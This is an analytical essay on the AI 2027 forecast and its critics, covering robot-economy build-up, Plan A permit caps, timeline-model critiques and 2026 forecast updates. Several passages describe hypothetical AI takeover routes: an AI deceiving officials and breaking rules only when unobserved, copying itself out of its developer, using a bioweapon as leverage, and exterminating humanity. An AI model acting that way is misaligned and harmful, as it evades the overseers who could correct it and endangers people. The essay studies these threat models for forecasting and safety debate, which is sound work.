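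This is a strong argument against expecting a ban to last forever, but a weaker one for expecting governments to waive their rules in early 2028. A country whose neighbour is getting rich needs time to notice, argue about it and change its laws. The first country to waive its rules also needs car plants, gear suppliers and chips, and only a few countries have enough of these to start quickly. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries all kept their rules, a permissive country elsewhere would start slowly.

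### Plan A and the robot permits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, also describes what would happen if governments chose to slow down. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

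In AI 2027, special economic zones free AI-run industry from the rules, whereas in Plan A they are the only places where it may operate, and the countries in the deal can monitor what happens inside. According to details quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on LessWrong, the countries limit growth in their total production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and demand is so high that a permit for one costs about $200,000.

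"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. A limit of fourfold growth a year still allows production to double every six months, nearly as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War. Total American output grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033, doubling about every 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* likewise describes an economy that roughly doubles every year.

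A $200,000 permit would lengthen the payback time of Binder's $30,000 robot from six weeks to about ten and a half months, which many companies would still accept. Wages would probably fall as robots became common, so payback could take longer. The reviewer expects the limit to slow growth more than Plan A does, and guesses that the economy would grow 30 to 60 percent a year, doubling every 18 months to two and a half years.

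Agreeing on the numbers would be difficult. The reviewer says a limit based on population would reduce China's lead in robots over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to define a robot, which could matter a great deal if, as in AI 2027, many of the new machines were fixed to the floor and looked more like machine tools.

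Other critics doubt that there would be a deal at all. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes China's leaders will cooperate once they understand the danger. They might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI that they control to a stronger one that exposes their research to foreigners. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement mostly makes everyone's research visible, and that the most powerful countries then decide what to ban through threats and bargaining. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, openly describes the proposal as a wish list.

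These are good reasons to doubt that Plan A will happen, but they don't make the politics in AI 2027 more likely. In AI 2027, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American public mostly wants to negotiate, but the president refuses because he thinks he is winning. A different president could accept. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in a note to the slowdown ending that a deal might include introducing AI across society more slowly. Even a modest version of this would delay the factories by more than the scenario's schedule allows.

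Timing would matter as much as the terms. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main agreement and negotiate about them a year or two later, because arguing over numbers could delay everything else. But if production were already growing fourfold a year, negotiators who waited two years would face a robot industry 16 times as large, with 16 times as much money behind the companies opposing a limit.

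## What sets the date of takeover

AI 2027 puts two and a half years between superintelligence and the extermination of humanity in mid-2030, though the AI could probably have won well before then. The timeline up to that point divides into three intervals that depend on different things.

| Interval | Dates in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching superintelligence | April 2025 to December 2027 | The pace of AI research |
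| Building the robot economy | Early 2028 to some time in 2029 or 2030 | Factories, robots, doubling times and permits |
| Deliberate waiting | Overlaps with the build-up and ends in mid-2030 | How certain of success the AI wants to be |

The story gives no date by which robots could have kept everything running on their own, so readers cannot tell how many of the last 30 months the AI needed and how many it chose to take.

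### Why the AI waits

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, using the disruption of the time as a pretext. It decides against this because people could probably still cut its power. Instead it makes itself useful to officials and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will notice. The project says this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of staying in control.

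In AI 2027, everyone knows by 2029 that people would lose a fight with the AIs. Consensus-1 still waits, because more power makes success more certain. Even in early 2030, it spends about three months building around human settlements before it attacks.

On AXRP, Lifland said the AI waits mostly because it has no reason to hurry. The main risk in waiting is that people take back control, which the AI considers extremely unlikely. Before it kills anyone, it wants to be sure its factories can run without people. Some people argue that a superintelligence would rush because a few galaxies pass out of its reach every year, but Lifland thinks the loss is too small to matter. He also mentioned solar flares and asteroids as possible reasons to act early.

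He accepted that it might be strange for the AI to be sure of its political control but unsure that it can manage without people. This makes sense if acting too early is much worse for the AI than waiting too long. An AI that kills its workers and then can't make some essential part may never recover, whereas one that waits another six months loses almost nothing.

Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, because moving people out of the way instead of killing them would slow its industry only a little. Human extinction, the last dated event in the story, might therefore never follow the takeover. He thinks the point of no return comes at the end of 2027.

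### How far the robot assumptions move the date

A simple example shows how much depends on the guesses about factories. It makes these assumptions:

- Superintelligence arrives at the end of December 2027, and factory conversion starts immediately.
- A conversion at the wartime pace takes three years, so one at five times that pace takes 7.2 months.
- Robots do no useful work until the conversion ends.
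- They can then do a quarter of the work needed to replace human labour, so their capacity has to double twice.
- Capacity doubles at a constant rate, with no gains from better designs and no delays from permits.

The time until robots could replace human labour is then

T = c + n × D

where *c* is the conversion time, *n* is the number of doublings and *D* is the doubling time.

| Conversion | Doubling time | Robots could replace human labour by | Delay |
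|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the wartime pace | 1 year | August 2030 | – |
| Wartime pace | 1 year | January 2033 | 2.4 years |
| Five times the wartime pace | 2 years | August 2032 | 2 years |
| Wartime pace | 2 years | January 2035 | 4.4 years |

Assuming that the robots start with a quarter of the capacity they need puts the first row close to the story's date, but there is little other reason to choose that share. The choice matters a lot because it sets the number of doublings needed. A slow conversion causes a single delay, whereas a longer doubling time adds a delay at every doubling. If the robots started with less than about 19 percent, the doubling time would matter more than the conversion.

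The number of doublings depends on whose work the robots have to do. At the story's rate of a million a month, factories make 12 million robots in a year. If each did the work of four people, as in Binder's central case, they could replace 48 million workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so a year's output of very good robots might be enough to replace them without any doublings. Replacing all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take six doublings. An AI that only has to keep itself running could therefore act years before one that has to replace every worker.

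The example is also generous to the scenario in one respect, because it leaves out the slow early growth in Binder's model.

In every row, superintelligence still arrives in December 2027, people lose control then, and the AI's preference for certainty stays the same. If its robots were ready by late 2029, a delay of a few months would only shorten the wait, and the extermination could still happen in mid-2030. Longer delays would postpone it.

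A later superintelligence might not postpone the extermination at all. Suppose it arrives a year late, but ordinary companies keep building robots and double their capacity in that year. The AI then starts with half of the capacity it needs instead of a quarter, so it waits for one doubling instead of two. If each doubling takes a year, the date in the first row stays the same. Human managers might not achieve such fast growth across the whole industry, but any growth would make up for part of the delay.

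### The critique of the original timelines model

Most critics have concentrated on the date of superintelligence. The best-known technical critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a physicist who blogs as titotal. It examines the model used to forecast when coding would be automated. That model relied partly on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person.

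The model gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all the later ones together can't extend the total beyond

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

months. The horizon then becomes infinite, however short it was at the beginning. titotal showed that this made the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how capable AI already was.

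To see how strong the effect is, suppose the first doubling takes six months and AI can automate coding once its horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 months | 38 months |
| 15 seconds | 92 months | 48 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts with a horizon 60 times shorter reaches the goal only ten months later. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and the evidence for that shape was weak. titotal found that the curve, extended backwards, matched METR's past measurements poorly. He also showed that several other curves fit the same few data points but gave very different dates.

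The AI Futures Project's main argument for the curve is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards one day. It doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had pointed out problems earlier. But he thought titotal's critique was too dismissive of the value of such forecasts.

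When the group replaced the model in December 2025, its forecast date for automated coding moved three to five years further into the future, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. The group deserves credit for publishing such a large correction, but a forecast that can move by several years with a new model needs wide error margins.

### How the forecasts moved earlier again

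The group's forecasts moved in the other direction during 2026. The milestones below differ from row to row, so the dates aren't directly comparable. An automated coder, which can replace a company's programmers, comes before a superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's median: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029; Lifland's: mid-2032 |
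| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028; Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Whole group: likely in 2027 |

The first reversal came in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the new model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates only slightly but changed their method. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be.

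Their preferred alternative measures how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and extrapolates the excess over 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. Doubling that excess gives a speedup of 2, and doubling it again gives 3. This method measures something much closer to the milestone, but it depends on estimating the speedup correctly.

In early 2026 the group had also graded the events of 2025 against the scenario, and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Much of that score came from benchmarks and data centre construction. The speedup of research by AI, which drives the story from 2027 onwards, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. At a constant 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become 49, ending around May 2029. The group's later estimate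 of 70 to 90 percent would put superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029.

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

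Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

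The main estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an overall doubling implies an AI contribution of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, and METR's range becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 corresponds to an overall speedup of about 1.25, because the multiplier applies only to algorithms. At the bottom of METR's adjusted range, Anthropic would be several months behind the scenario.

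Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR's central estimate suggests that report is out of date, though its range is wide enough that the report could still be right.

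Lifland and colleagues also tried several methods of forecasting when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Their full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the other simple methods mostly give dates in between. The methods aren't independent, since several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

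In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027. In the AXRP interview, recorded before these updates, Lifland's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was still about two years, though he thought it could easily take ten.

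The writer Ramez Naam reaches a very different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 would predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

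Naam and METR could both be right about the present. A company can speed up its research considerably by giving AI thousands of short tasks while people handle the long, messy ones. But an AI that replaces the researchers has to do the long tasks too. Naam's data therefore give more reason to doubt that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 than to doubt that research is already faster. The data also include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

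### Losing control and becoming dispensable

An AI could control a country while people still ran its power stations, just as governments rule without doing most of the work themselves. It would need a robot economy only to do without those workers, so objections about robot hands, gears and chip plants apply mainly to that step and less to taking control.

In AI 2027, people lose control about two and a half years before the AI kills them. Lifland told AXRP that an AI has good reason to stay inside the company that built it. If it escaped, it would have far fewer chips than the company's next AI, and anyone who noticed would unite against it. If it stays, executives and officials gradually let it make their decisions because it makes them so much more productive, and this handover doesn't require robots.

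An AI could use violence before it was self-sufficient. Lifland described a strategy he remembered from Clymer's scenario, in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. The survivors then supply the labour. He thought this looked harder than staying inside the company, but an AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor might have little to lose by trying.

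*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) separates robots from loss of control even more clearly. Romeo Dean, who also worked on AI 2027, wrote it over three Sundays. In his scenario, the robots come before superintelligence. By early 2032, China has 200 million robots and makes 100 million a year, while the United States has 40 million. AI companies fully automate coding in January 2033, and the story then splits into a fast branch and a slow one.

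In the fast branch, a leading American company automates all of its AI research within a month and has a superintelligence by the end of the summer. The company tried to train it to love humans and partly succeeded. The AI looks after people as a child looks after toys, then loses interest and spreads into space. About a century later, its values have changed enough that it destroys the solar system. People lose control because they train and release an AI with the wrong values, and the number of robots on Earth matters little.

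In the slow branch, AI has to learn from experience in real jobs, and superintelligence takes more than two years. China's robots help it build chip factories faster than the United States can. Sabotage on both sides escalates into a war fought largely with drones and robots. China wins the war and keeps control of its AI. Robots affect which country wins, but not whether AI takes over. In a disclaimer, romeo says the different outcomes reflect the speed of takeoff, not a belief that China is better at preventing an AI takeover.

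The story's robot numbers may be too high. China had about two million industrial robots in 2024, so reaching 200 million by 2032 means doubling the stock about every 14 months for eight years, mostly under human management. Making 100 million robots a year by early 2032 also looks very high next to the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière thought plausible for 2030, even though the story's figure includes other kinds of robot.

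It also applies a speedup to a historical precedent, much as AI 2027 does with factories. China develops lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, twice as fast as the Dutch company ASML did, and later four times as fast, because China can take apart ASML's machines, hire its former employees and spend far more each year. After talking to experts, romeo decided that these dates were closer to a 30th-percentile forecast than to his median.

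Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers, gets money and recruits people to work for it. It then releases a virus that causes cancer in many of those it infects. People need AI to design their treatments, so they give it more computing power, and robots replace workers who have died. Sable keeps humanity going because it still needs the labour. It can build tiny machines that make people unnecessary only after it becomes far more intelligent.

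Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible route and give no year for it. Slow progress in robotics would lengthen the middle of the story, when Sable depends on human workers, but would hardly affect the escape or the plague. The ending depends more on whether the tiny machines are possible, and how soon, than on how fast a car factory can switch to robots.

Some warnings from late 2026 also concern control more than robots. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Nobody expects a self-sufficient robot economy by then, so such an AI would still depend on people. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about these risks still expect the extreme ones in a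 few years rather than a few months.

Slow progress in robotics could still help people regain control by giving them more time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that they discover what the AI is planning and shut it down. The total chance is about 12 percent over the 2.6 years in the first row of the sensitivity example, and about 30 percent over the seven years in the last row. Lifland would presumably put the yearly chance much lower, because by 2028 the AI advises most of the people who would have to order the shutdown.
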